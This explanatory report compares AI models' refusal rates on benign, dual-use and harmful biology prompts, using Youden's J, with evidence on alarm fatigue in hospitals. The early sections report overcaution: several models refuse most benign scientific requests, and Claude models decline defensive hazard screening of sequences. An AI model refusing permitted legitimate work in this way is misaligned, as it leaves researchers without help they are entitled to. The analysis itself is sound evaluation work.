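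They also ranked the models by Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate. A perfect classifier has a J of 1, and one that flags harmful and legitimate requests equally often has a J of 0. On an ROC plot, J is the classifier's vertical distance above the diagonal, which represents guessing. For the main ranking, they used the refusal rate on dual-use prompts as a proxy for recall and the refusal rate on benign prompts as a proxy for the false positive rate.

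| Model | Refused, benign | Refused, dual-use | Refused, all tiers | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.298 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.132 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.004 |

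Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate but first by J, while Kimi K2.6 ranked first by refusal rate and thirteenth by J. The rankings differ because refusing a benign prompt raises the refusal rate but lowers J. A model that refuses everything has the highest possible refusal rate but a J of 0, the same as a model that refuses nothing.

The change from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 illustrates this. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so stricter safeguards could only add refusals in the other two tiers. Opus 4.7 usually refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, and 21 of them were benign. The overall refusal rate rose by about 16 percentage points, which could look like better safety, but J fell by 65%.

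J also has a weakness, because it gives one percentage point of recall the same weight as one percentage point of false positive rate. In a service with 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, one point of recall means catching one more harmful request a day, while one point of false positive rate means blocking about 100,000 more legitimate ones. Choosing the threshold with the highest J therefore treats one miss as being as bad as about 100,000 false alarms. That might be reasonable for a biological weapon, but whoever sets the threshold should choose that weighting deliberately.

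### How far to trust RefusalBench

The most important limitation is that the dual-use prompts ask for help with dangerous targets in what could be legitimate research. For example, a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin might help neutralize it. If a policy allows that work, the Claude models' 100% refusal rate in this tier partly measures over-refusal. But even some refusals of benign prompts are correct under a policy as broad as Fable 5's, which covers molecular design whatever the purpose.

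Weidener and colleagues therefore calculated J a second time, using 15 prompts that openly ask for something more harmful and have no defensive or medical purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's J rose from 0.132 to 0.922 because it refused 96% of these prompts. Its safeguards therefore look poor or excellent depending on whether they were meant to stop all work on dangerous targets or only openly harmful requests. Grok 4.20 ranked first in both calculations.

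Seven models each gave 75 answers to 15 harmful prompts, and every answer was a refusal. Weidener and colleagues treat the 75 answers as independent and give a 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate that starts at 95.1%. If the 15 prompts are the independent samples instead, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 18%.

AI judges did most of the grading. They agreed closely, and when all three gave different labels, they nearly always disagreed about the type of refusal. But deciding whether a model refused is much easier than deciding whether it should have, and no panel of experts labelled which borderline prompts should be refused. The paper's definition of a strict refusal also varies, sometimes including unusable answers and sometimes leaving out deflections. This changes the figures slightly, and one passage gives the range of refusal rates as 0.6% to 94.9%.

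A simple count of refusals also does not show partial help. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave partial answers to 64.3% of the dual-use prompts. Some of these may have been harmless background and others useful instructions with a warning attached, but Weidener and colleagues did not measure which answers were which.

All five authors work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and mention being refused help with tasks their field considers routine, so they have an interest in persuading AI companies to block less. But they published their code and all but the 15 harmful prompts, so other researchers can check the main results.

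Finally, the test measures each product as a whole, so it can't show whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate classifier. Almost all refusals from Claude models (99.8%) cited safety policy, which is consistent with a separate classifier but doesn't prove that one was responsible. The difference hardly matters to users, but it matters to engineers because retraining the model won't fix an error in the classifier.

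### Refusals by class in the BioFirewall study

In a second comparison, from the study of genome-editing software, Ali and colleagues asked three Claude models to judge whether protein sequences were hazardous. The set had 482 toxin proxies, which are safe stand-ins for dangerous proteins, and 362 benign sequences. The models often declined to give a verdict.

| Model | Declined, toxin proxies | Declined, benign | Declined, all | Difference between classes (J) |
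|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 399 of 482 (82.8%) | 136 of 362 (37.6%) | 63.4% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 368 of 482 (76.3%) | 24 of 362 (6.6%) | 46.4% | 0.70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 482 | 0 of 362 | 0% | 0 |

As in RefusalBench, the model that declined most often was not the best at telling the two classes apart. Sonnet 5 declined slightly more of the toxin proxies than Opus 4.8, but nearly six times as many of the benign sequences.

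These refusals are only a rough guide to recall. The models' task was defensive, to screen for hazards, so refusing to look at a toxin was not clearly the right response. The result also depends on how refusals are counted. Opus 4.8 identified 28.1% of the toxin proxies it engaged with, but its recall rises to 83.0% if each refusal counts as a warning. Ali and colleagues caution that a refusal can correlate with hazard without the model having assessed the sequence. They were also comparing the models with their own software, and they sent each request only once.

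The results for Haiku 4.5 also give reason for caution about AI graders, because a language model that can recognize a refusal may be unable to recognize a dangerous protein. Haiku 4.5 gave a verdict on every sequence and allowed all 482 toxin proxies, often with specific and plausible reasons. The best AI judge that Quan and colleagues tried recognized only 17.5% of the sequences that their software had identified as likely toxins.

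### Errors per request, per session and per user

An error rate can be a share of requests, sessions or users, and these can differ greatly. Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5 was under 5% of sessions, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* described the safeguards as firing on about 5% of a user's queries. If sessions average 20 requests and each affected session has one flagged request, 5% of sessions is only 0.25% of requests.

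A low false-flag rate per request can mean a much higher rate per user. If each legitimate request has an independent 0.05% chance of being falsely flagged, someone who makes 200 such requests has about a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰).

In practice, the chance of a false flag varies between users, and one false flag makes another more likely for the same user. A virologist is far more likely than most users to be wrongly flagged, and whatever caused the flag will probably appear in the virologist's next request too. CSO reported that Fable 5 rerouted routine security tasks for Rob T. Lee, which may be another example.

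If a million users each make 200 legitimate requests, a 0.05% false positive rate produces 100,000 false flags. If these are spread randomly across users, about 95,000 people get at least one, and hardly anyone gets more than two. If they all fall on the 10,000 users who work in biology or security, each has an average of 10 requests flagged, or 5% of their total. The overall false positive rate is the same in both cases.

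Error rates can vary within one profession. In RefusalBench, the Claude models refused 10.1% of benign prompts about predicting a protein's structure but 83.6% of those about designing enzymes. An average for all biologists would hide this difference.

For this reason, a developer needs samples from the affected groups as well as from all users. In the illustration where the false flags fall on 1% of users, a random sample of 6,000 requests would include about 60 from that group and only about 3 false flags. A sample of 6,000 requests from biologists and security workers alone would include about 300 false flags, enough to find out which tasks cause them.

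## What clinical studies found about response to frequent false alarms

Frequent false alarms may also cause alarm fatigue in the staff who review flags. Most of the evidence on this comes from hospitals, where nurses and doctors have worked with frequent alarms for decades. Researchers who study hospital alarms agree that most require no action and that staff leave many unanswered. They have found it harder to show that false alarms are the reason staff don't respond.

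### Overload, learned distrust and habituation

People may respond less to frequent alarms because they have too many to deal with, have learned that the alarms are usually wrong, or no longer notice a familiar signal. Each explanation predicts a different pattern and suggests a different remedy.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Response falls in busy periods and recovers afterwards | Fewer alarms or more staff |
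| Learned distrust | Response depends on precision and differs between types of alarm | More accurate alarms, and time for people to notice |
| Habituation | Response declines over the months after an alarm is introduced, even if it is accurate | Changing or retiring the alarm |

The same data often fit all three explanations. Suppose a nurse used to get 10 alarms a shift, 5 of them real, and now gets 50, still with 5 real. The number of alarms has risen fivefold, precision has dropped from 50% to 10%, and the nurse hears the same sound far more often. If the nurse responds more slowly, any of these changes could be the reason. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change one while holding the others steady, which is much easier in a laboratory than on a ward.

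### Laboratory experiments

In experiments that Breznitz (1984) described in *Cry Wolf*, volunteers expected an electric shock, learned that it would not come, and later received a second warning. They showed weaker physical signs of fear the second time. Breznitz called this loss of credibility the false alarm effect. The experiments suggest that distrust can begin after a single false alarm, although people who feel less afraid may still act.

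Later experiments measured how people acted on alarms. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) found that people responded more slowly to a warning when its precision was lower. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), alarms interrupted volunteers while they worked on another task. About 90% of the volunteers roughly matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering about a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The others answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

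Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is usually a poor strategy. If 25 of 100 alarms are true and nothing distinguishes them from the rest, someone who answers 25 at random will answer only about 6 of the true ones. It would be better to answer every alarm if missing an emergency would be very harmful, or none if the other task matters more. Answering only some alarms is reasonable, however, when people can tell which are more likely to be true.

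False alarms can also change what people do when no alarm sounds. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings*, distinguished compliance (acting on an alarm) from reliance (trusting that all is well when there isn't one). In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance and missed detections reduce reliance. For example, a nurse whose monitor often missed emergencies would check the patient more often even when the monitor was quiet.

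Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested this idea in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Volunteers did a tracking task while an automated aid helped them watch for system faults. As expected, an aid that often missed faults seemed to reduce only reliance, meaning trust that no alarm meant no fault. An aid that often gave false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance, meaning readiness to act on an alarm, and hurt overall performance more than misses did. People who stop believing an alarm may therefore also stop trusting the aid when no alarm sounds, and go back to checking everything themselves.

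Ignoring an unreliable alarm can also free attention for other work. In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), student pilots did a task similar to flying while a cockpit display warned them of possible conflicts with other aircraft. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied with fewer alerts but performed better on the flying task.

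These experiments are good evidence for learned distrust, because the researchers controlled the alarms' accuracy. But the volunteers were often students, they practised for hours rather than years, and no patient was at risk.

### How many hospital alarms need a response

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports a study that recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most only displayed a message, but 381,560 were audible, an average of 187 per bed per day.

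Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm against the patient's other signals. For example, an alarm for a stopped heart was false if the patient's blood pressure hadn't fallen. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false, which means a precision of about 11%. These figures don't cover other alarms, such as those for low blood oxygen.

A correct alarm may still need no response. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal, 93% were for episodes too short to warrant treatment. Researchers who study how staff respond therefore often count non-actionable alarms, which include false alarms and true ones that require no intervention. Paine and colleagues' *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016) found that the share of actionable alarms ranged from under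 1% to 36% across hospital settings.

*Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms from blood-oxygen monitors in a Kenyan newborn unit. Of these, 87% lasted 30 seconds or less, so many of the babies had probably recovered before anyone could have reached them.

These counts don't measure how staff respond. Drew and colleagues mention a death that was widely publicized in 2010. The patient's monitor gave several low heart rate alarms before cardiac arrest, but nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators cited alarm fatigue as a contributing factor. The case shows how serious an unanswered alarm can be, but researchers need to measure nurses' response times to find out whether frequent alarms generally slow them down.

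### Nurses' response times after many alarms

Of the 24 observational studies that Paine and colleagues reviewed, only two tested whether nurses respond more slowly when they get more alarms. One was Bonafide and colleagues' *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015). The researchers filmed 210 hours of 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital. Staff reviewed the recordings and judged which of the 5,070 alarms were actionable. In intensive care, 12.9% of the alarms about a patient's condition were actionable, compared with 1.0% on the general ward.

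For each potentially critical alarm that sounded while no clinician was in the room, Bonafide and colleagues measured how long the nurse took to enter or look in through a door or window. They compared this time with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. The table gives response times in minutes, estimated with a statistical model, and also the observed median for the ward.

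| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care, model | Ward, model | Ward, observed median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 | 7.7 | 9.8 |
| 30–79 | 5.3 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 | 8.3 |

By the model's estimates, response times roughly doubled on the ward and tripled in intensive care between the groups with the fewest and the most preceding alarms. In the observed ward data, the median response time after 80 or more alarms was 8.3 minutes, slightly shorter than in the lowest group. But the slowest quarter of responses took at least 57.6 minutes in the highest group, compared with 17.8 minutes in the lowest. The highest group contained only 58 alarms, so a few patients could account for much of the difference.

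The sample was too small for Bonafide and colleagues to adjust for the nurse's workload or the patient's illness. A nurse may also have known that a particular child set off alarms by moving around, and sensibly waited. Unlike general fatigue, this knowledge would not delay the nurse's response to another child.

In the other study, by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues, nurses on an adult ward took a median of 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms, and 45.4 seconds for the quarter with the fewest. They were no slower with patients who had more false alarms, so the pattern fits overload better than distrust. However, the difference in response time was small and barely statistically significant.

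Bonafide and colleagues then ran a larger study, filming 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours. This time they could adjust for other influences. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours no longer had any effect on response time. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, but it varied greatly with the circumstances:

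| Circumstance | Adjusted median response time |
|---|---|
| Lethal arrhythmia alarm, compared with other alarms | 1.2 vs 10.4 minutes |
| Nurse caring for one patient, compared with more than two | 3.5 vs 10.6 minutes |
| Nurse with under a year of experience, compared with a year or more | 4.4 vs 8.8 minutes |
| Earlier alarms had required intervention, compared with none | 5.5 vs 10.7 minutes |
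| No family in the room, compared with family present | 6.3 vs 11.7 minutes |

The effect of having several patients suggests overload, as does the finding in the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* that nurses responded slightly more slowly with each hour of a shift. The faster response to patients who had already needed help suggests that nurses learn which patients' alarms to trust. The effect of experience is harder to interpret, because experienced nurses may have become habituated to alarms, come to distrust them, or become better at recognizing the ones that can wait.

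Two hours is also short compared with a career. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports the researchers' conclusion that long-term exposure may matter more than short-term exposure. This is plausible, but nearly every nurse on such a ward has had long-term exposure, so there are few unexposed nurses to compare them with. The 2017 result is therefore evidence against a rapid effect of recent alarms, but it does not rule out one that builds up slowly.

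*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025), a Swedish study, covers 396,011 alarms collected from three emergency departments over two months. About 86% were technical, such as a warning that a sensor had come loose. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm high-severity alarms and 132 seconds for low-severity ones.

When alarms were more frequent, staff took longer to confirm them, especially low-severity ones. The median confirmation time rose by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour for high-severity alarms, and for every 4.8 extra alarms an hour for low-severity ones. Technical alarms alone varied from about 100 an hour in the early morning to 350 in the afternoon. If the relationship is linear, that increase of 250 an hour would add about 2 seconds to the high-severity median and about 52 seconds to the low-severity median. The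 high-severity estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a quarter of a second to about 4 seconds.

The staff seem to have been overloaded and to have set priorities, since they let the minor alarms wait and kept answering the serious ones. But Johansson and colleagues couldn't tell which alarms were true, and confirming an alarm on the monitor isn't the same as helping the patient. They also lacked data on how many alarms each nurse had heard. In interviews with 20 staff, some thought that colleagues still reacted quickly to the most serious alarms, while one nurse compared the constant false alarms to "the boy who cried wolf". A physician described everyone ignoring an alarm because they assume it is someone else's job.

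### How nurses choose which alarms to answer

Nurses' response rates may be low for reasons other than fatigue or inattention. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, filmed the rooms of ten babies in a Dutch neonatal intensive care unit for about 2,400 hours. The babies' equipment produced 5,967 critical alarms, which also went to devices the nurses carried. When no nurse was in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds for 26% of the alarms.

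Most of the 56 nurses who completed a questionnaire nevertheless considered critical alarms clinically relevant. They said they looked at their device first and used what they knew about the baby to decide whether to go. The recordings are consistent with this. The odds that a nurse would come were about 1.5 times as high for a slow heart rate as for low oxygen, and they rose by 15% for every 20 seconds an alarm continued. Nurses also came faster to unstable babies than to those with chronic illness. Half of the low-oxygen alarms lasted 10 seconds or less, so a nurse who waited a moment often found the problem had passed.

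Becker's Hospital Review describes a smaller study in which researchers accompanied nine nurses on a general children's ward for 61.3 hours. The nurses chose not to respond to 67% of alarms, most often because the situation was reassuring, such as when a medical team was already in the room.

Selective response works well if nurses can recognize the important alarms. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reports that in its 2017 study nurses answered actionable alarms in under a minute on average, and suggests that they were good at predicting which ones mattered. This is encouraging, but the study included only 50 actionable alarms. The definition of "actionable" may also make the nurses' responses look better than they were. In the 2015 study, an alarm counted as actionable if it led to an intervention, or if reviewers thought it should have. If a nurse arrived late and the problem had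 resolved itself, reviewers could easily have classified the alarm as non-actionable.

Much of this skill depends on information that the alarm doesn't provide, such as a patient's history or the sight of a doctor at the bedside. Staff who receive an alarm without context would have to judge it by its past reliability, as the volunteers did in the laboratory.

### Reminders and drug alerts on a computer

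Doctors also receive on-screen alerts when they open a patient's record or prescribe a drug. These alerts are more like a reviewer's queue of flags than monitor alarms are, because each one appears as text and the software logs what the clinician does next.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested competing explanations of alert fatigue using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The records covered 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders to provide care such as vaccines and cancer screening. Clinicians typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders.

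Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. The likelihood of acceptance was 30% lower with each additional reminder (for instance, 14% instead of 20%). It was also 10% lower (for instance, 18% instead of 20%) with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients and visits per year had no detectable effect.

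The 30% figure is less alarming if a clinician only has time to act on a limited amount of advice in each visit. A clinician who sees three reminders and accepts 20% of them accepts an average of 0.6 per visit, while one who sees four and accepts 14% accepts 0.56. On these numbers, the extra reminder lowers the acceptance rate sharply but barely changes the amount of recommended care. The extra reminder still achieves nothing and may displace a more useful one.

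The finding on repeated reminders has more than one possible explanation. Ancker and colleagues counted repeats as a source of overload because clinicians must spend effort dismissing them. But they also chose repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts, which people might ignore because they have learned to distrust them. Low acceptance could also cause the repeats, since a reminder that a clinician ignores may reappear at the next visit.

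Ancker and colleagues tested for habituation, which they call desensitization, by tracking how often 46 clinicians accepted six new reminders. Acceptance did not peak early and then decline, as it should have if novelty had been important. This is the most direct test of habituation among the hospital studies, but it is small. The clinics had also used the same record system since 2003, so many of the clinicians may have grown used to reminders in general before these six appeared.

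Other studies did find declines. Ancker and colleagues cite one in which doctors' response to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006) describes another in which the override rate rose from about 50% to 75% in five years. In both cases, doctors could have become habituated to the alerts, but they might also have learned that the alerts were rarely useful.

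The drug alerts in Ancker's study are weak evidence about fatigue because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, leaving almost no room for a further decline. Contrary to a simple overload account, and to what Ancker and colleagues expected, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders. Each additional drug alert was associated with nearly double the acceptance. This suggests that the total number of interruptions matters less than the number of a particular kind, or that clinicians with many drug alerts differ in some way that the study didn't measure.

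### Studies that found no effect of alert volume

Van der Sijs and colleagues compared published studies and could not see higher override rates where alerts were more frequent. Higher rates would be expected if frequent alerts generally wore doctors down. At an Amsterdam hospital, 36% of drug orders triggered an alert, and doctors overrode 90% of the alerts. In Boston clinics, 14% of orders triggered an alert, and doctors overrode 94%. In Montreal clinics, 30% of orders triggered an alert, and doctors overrode 55%.

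Van der Sijs and colleagues caution that they had few studies to compare. The hospitals also used different alerts and defined alert severity differently, which could hide an effect within each hospital. But Ancker and colleagues also cite later work by Bryant and colleagues that found no correlation between alert volume and override rate.

A more recent review, *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* (2022), found mixed evidence. It covered 60 articles and grouped the possible influences on acceptance into 75 factors. Alert frequency was one of only two factors with contradictory results, raising acceptance in one study and lowering it in another. The review treated the number of alerts per clinician as a separate factor, and a higher number was associated with lower acceptance. Only nine studies tested whether acceptance changed after a deliberate intervention.

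Like clinicians, air traffic controllers receive urgent alarms, in their case when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar data around 497 of these alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late, and aircraft did not come too close more often.

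Controllers had often begun to redirect the aircraft before the alert appeared, because they could see the conflict developing on their own screens. The alert was a backup, so distrusting it did little harm. About half of the software's alerts were also correct, a far higher share than for most hospital monitors. The reassuring result from the five facilities may not hold for much less reliable systems. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a West African system and judged 313 of them false.

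### Justified overrides and missed warnings

An override is a mistake only if the alert deserved action. In one of the studies that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, independent reviewers agreed with 95.6% of doctors' overrides of valid alerts. A doctor may have good reason to override a valid alert if, for instance, a risky drug combination is still the best option or the patient has tolerated it before. Across three studies, harmful drug events followed between 2.3% and 6% of overrides. Two of those studies also counted preventable events, which followed 0.8% of overrides in one and none in the other.

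In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) studied 382 drug alerts in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse used patient records to judge each alert and the doctor's response to it. They considered only 28 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant. Doctors overrode 92.9% of the alerts, and the reviewers judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate.

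Doctors made the right decision in 92.4% of all cases, but a doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would have done about as well, because nearly all the alerts were irrelevant. The 28 relevant alerts are a better test of judgement. Doctors wrongly overrode 15 of them, so they made the right decision in only 46% of the cases where the alert could have helped. A high share of overrides can therefore be justified even when doctors often fail to act on true warnings, for the same reason that a classifier can be accurate overall and still have low recall.

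These failures don't prove alarm fatigue. Doctors may have missed the relevant alerts because the wording was unclear or because this system let them continue without responding. Park and colleagues also chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors frequently overrode, so the figures don't represent all drug alerts. The reviewers often disagreed about whether a response was appropriate and settled many cases by discussion.

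Park and colleagues' record review also found that automatic logs can count overrides as accepted alerts. The sample included 182 alerts logged as accepted because the doctor had withdrawn the order. In at least 155 of these cases, the doctor prescribed the same drug again within 48 hours, which the researchers counted as an override. Studies that rely only on logs may greatly overestimate how often alerts change what doctors do.

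### What observational studies cannot establish

Nearly all the hospital studies compared patients, nurses or periods that already differed. Sicker patients set off more alarms and also need more care, which keeps nurses busy elsewhere. A correlation between alarms and slow responses could therefore come from the illness, the extra work or the alarms themselves. These differences can change a study's result. The association in Bonafide's first study did not appear in the second, which was larger and adjusted for other influences. But researchers can only adjust for what they measure, and nurses may act on impressions of a patient that no one recorded.

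Being observed can also change how people behave. Four of the 36 nurses in the 2015 study said they had responded faster because of the cameras. Others may have done so without noticing, in which case nurses ordinarily respond more slowly than they did on camera.

The main concern about alarm fatigue is that someone will ignore a true emergency, but in Bonafide's 2017 study only about 1 alarm in 235 was actionable. Researchers therefore mostly measure responses to alarms that required no action. A slower response to those may be harmless or even efficient, and it is weak evidence of how the same nurse would respond to an emergency.

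Experiments that change the number of alarms on real wards avoid some of these problems. Medical Xpress (2017) reports that one such intervention cut alarms by over 70% but, unexpectedly, did not improve response times.

Researchers also lack an agreed measure of alert fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of computer alerts for doctors. Only one review stated how it would determine whether alert fatigue was present, and it used the number of alerts, which measures doctors' exposure to alerts rather than the effect on them. Many others reported how often doctors overrode alerts, but only three reported how often the overrides were appropriate.

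Ray and colleagues suggest comparing override rates across types of alert. If doctors override every type at a similarly high rate, they have probably stopped distinguishing between them, and fatigue is a likely cause. If they override one type much more often than another, they are still making choices, although perhaps bad ones. Removing irrelevant alerts may help fatigued doctors, but doctors who underestimate a particular danger need a clearer explanation of it. For them, removing alerts could do harm, because some of those alerts might have been correct.

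Ray and colleagues recommend that future studies define alert fatigue as a significant, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. To apply this definition, a hospital must record how staff respond before alerts become frequent and judge which alerts warranted action. Ancker and colleagues followed new reminders from their launch but did not judge whether each was appropriate for the patient. Bonafide and colleagues judged every alarm, but the nurses had been hearing such alarms long before video recording began.

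## What happened when hospitals reduced their alarms

Hospitals have often cut their alarms by 40% or more, using changes much like relaxing a classifier's threshold. Most of these projects counted alarms carefully, but far fewer measured whether staff responded better to the remaining alarms or missed any emergencies.

Paine and colleagues' *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* found eight studies, published by April 2015, of attempts to reduce monitor alarms. Each took place in a single hospital, and only two were experiments. Five combined several changes, so their results can't show which change had an effect. A 2026 review, *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, still relies mostly on local quality-improvement projects.

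### Wider limits and short delays

A hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a measurement crosses a limit. Widening that limit, like raising a classifier's threshold, reduces the number of alarms but may remove some that mattered. The best test in the Paine review is a 1997 randomized trial by Rheineck-Leyssius, in a unit where patients recover from anaesthesia. It compared blood-oxygen monitors that sounded below 90%, the standard limit, with monitors that sounded below 85%. The lower limit produced 61% fewer alarms, but patients in that group had significantly more true episodes of low oxygen.

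A likely explanation is that an alarm at 90% prompted staff to help before the patient's oxygen fell further. If so, some alarms that looked unnecessary prevented emergencies. More episodes of low oxygen don't necessarily mean more lasting harm, but the trial suggests that an alarm may be useful even when nothing bad follows it.

A monitor can also wait a few seconds before sounding, which prevents alarms for brief dips that correct themselves. Using data from the same trial, researchers calculated that a 15-second delay would have cut alarms by about as much as the lower limit did, but staff would have learned later about sudden, severe drops in oxygen. Because the calculation used recorded data, it couldn't show how staff would have responded.

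Lowering the oxygen limit and delaying the alarm have different drawbacks. A monitor with an 85% limit never sounds for a patient who stays at 87% for ten minutes, but one with a 90% limit and a 15-second delay does. If a patient's oxygen suddenly drops to 60%, both monitors sound, but the one with the delay sounds 15 seconds later.

### Changes across whole hospital units

Boston Medical Center reported one of the largest reductions. Weekly audible alarms on one unit fell from 87,823 to 9,967, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Monitor adjustments reduce alarm fatigue at Boston hospital*. About three quarters of the fall came from heart-rate alarms. Some heart-rate alarms had previously reset themselves, so nurses could wait for them to stop. The hospital reclassified these as "crisis" alarms, which nurses had to check and act on every time. The Paine review also lists this project among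 those that widened alarm limits, so alarms went off less often.

Other hospitals made similar changes. Michael Wong describes projects at Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center and Johns Hopkins, the latter by Maria Cvach and Kelly Creighton Graham. Relias Media's *‘Alarm Fatigue’ Cured by Reducing Unnecessary Cardiac Monitor Warnings* (2016) describes one at Cincinnati Children's Hospital. The table combines these accounts with the Paine review's findings on safety.

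| Hospital | Main changes | Fall in alarms | Safety result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Medical Center | Wider limits; heart-rate alarms that nurses had to answer | 89% | No adverse events from missed monitor events; Code Blue emergencies halved |
| Johns Hopkins | New default limits and priority levels | 43% (critical alarms) | Not reported |
| Cincinnati Children's | Wider limits, delays, new electrodes, ending monitoring sooner | 78% | No missed acute deteriorations |
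| Dartmouth-Hitchcock | Wider limits and delays, with monitoring for all patients | No earlier rate reported | Fewer rescues and transfers to intensive care |

The safety results are encouraging but weak, partly because something else may have changed at the same time. Dartmouth-Hitchcock, for example, introduced monitoring for every patient along with the wider limits, and the extra monitoring could have prevented enough emergencies to hide any harm from the limits. In Boston, Code Blues (emergency calls, usually for cardiac arrest) are so rare on a single unit that the number could halve by chance.

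Johns Hopkins later extended its work across the hospital. Relias Media's *Bedside alarms reduced up to 74% in some units* reports a baseline of 350 alarms per patient per day in one 12-day analysis, and reductions of 24% to 74% across units. According to *Alarm management gets renewed focus*, the team first identified the most important alarms and made sure the most critical ones had a backup, then tested small changes in quick succession. Cvach questioned why monitors needed a second alarm for fast heart rhythms when they already had one for ventricular tachycardia. Removing a true duplicate is safer than widening a limit, because another alarm still covers the same emergency.

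### Limits fitted to the patient

A small share of patients often sets off most of the alarms. *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* reports a share of 9% to 25% on inpatient wards. Hospitals can therefore remove many alarms by adjusting the limits for a few patients, such as one whose heart rate is always slow, while keeping the standard limits for everyone else.

In a nonrandomized study by Clemenson and Tellson, included in the 2026 review, staff adjusted heart-rate and breathing-rate limits by 15%. Non-actionable alarms fell by 43%, and the review reports no loss of safety. Lehet, Lopez and colleagues sent nurses phone messages when a patient's alarms exceeded the unit's average, so that the nurses could adjust the limits. The total time that alarms sounded fell significantly across four units.

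Two other studies also measured how staff responded. Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues trained nurses in an Iranian intensive care unit to adjust alarm limits and delays and to replace electrodes daily (*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, 2021). The researchers observed the unit for 100 hours before the training and 100 hours after.

| | Before | After |
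|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 552 | 255 |
| True alarms, including technical ones | 142 | 267 |
| Effective responses | 270 (38.9% of alarms) | 245 (46.9% of alarms) |

The share of alarms that got an effective response rose, but the number of effective responses fell. True alarms nearly doubled over the same period, perhaps because the patients were sicker or the settings had changed. After the training, there were 267 true alarms and only 245 effective responses, so at least 22 true alarms got no effective response. The higher percentage therefore doesn't prove that nurses became better at answering true alarms. Yousefinya and colleagues did not report what happened to the patients.

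In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 30 nurses and nursing assistants to one of two alarm settings in a simulator. One group heard 8 actionable alarms and 10 non-actionable ones. The other heard the same 8 actionable alarms but only 3 non-actionable ones. The group with fewer alarms addressed 86.7% of them, compared with 68.9% in the other group, and made fewer errors.

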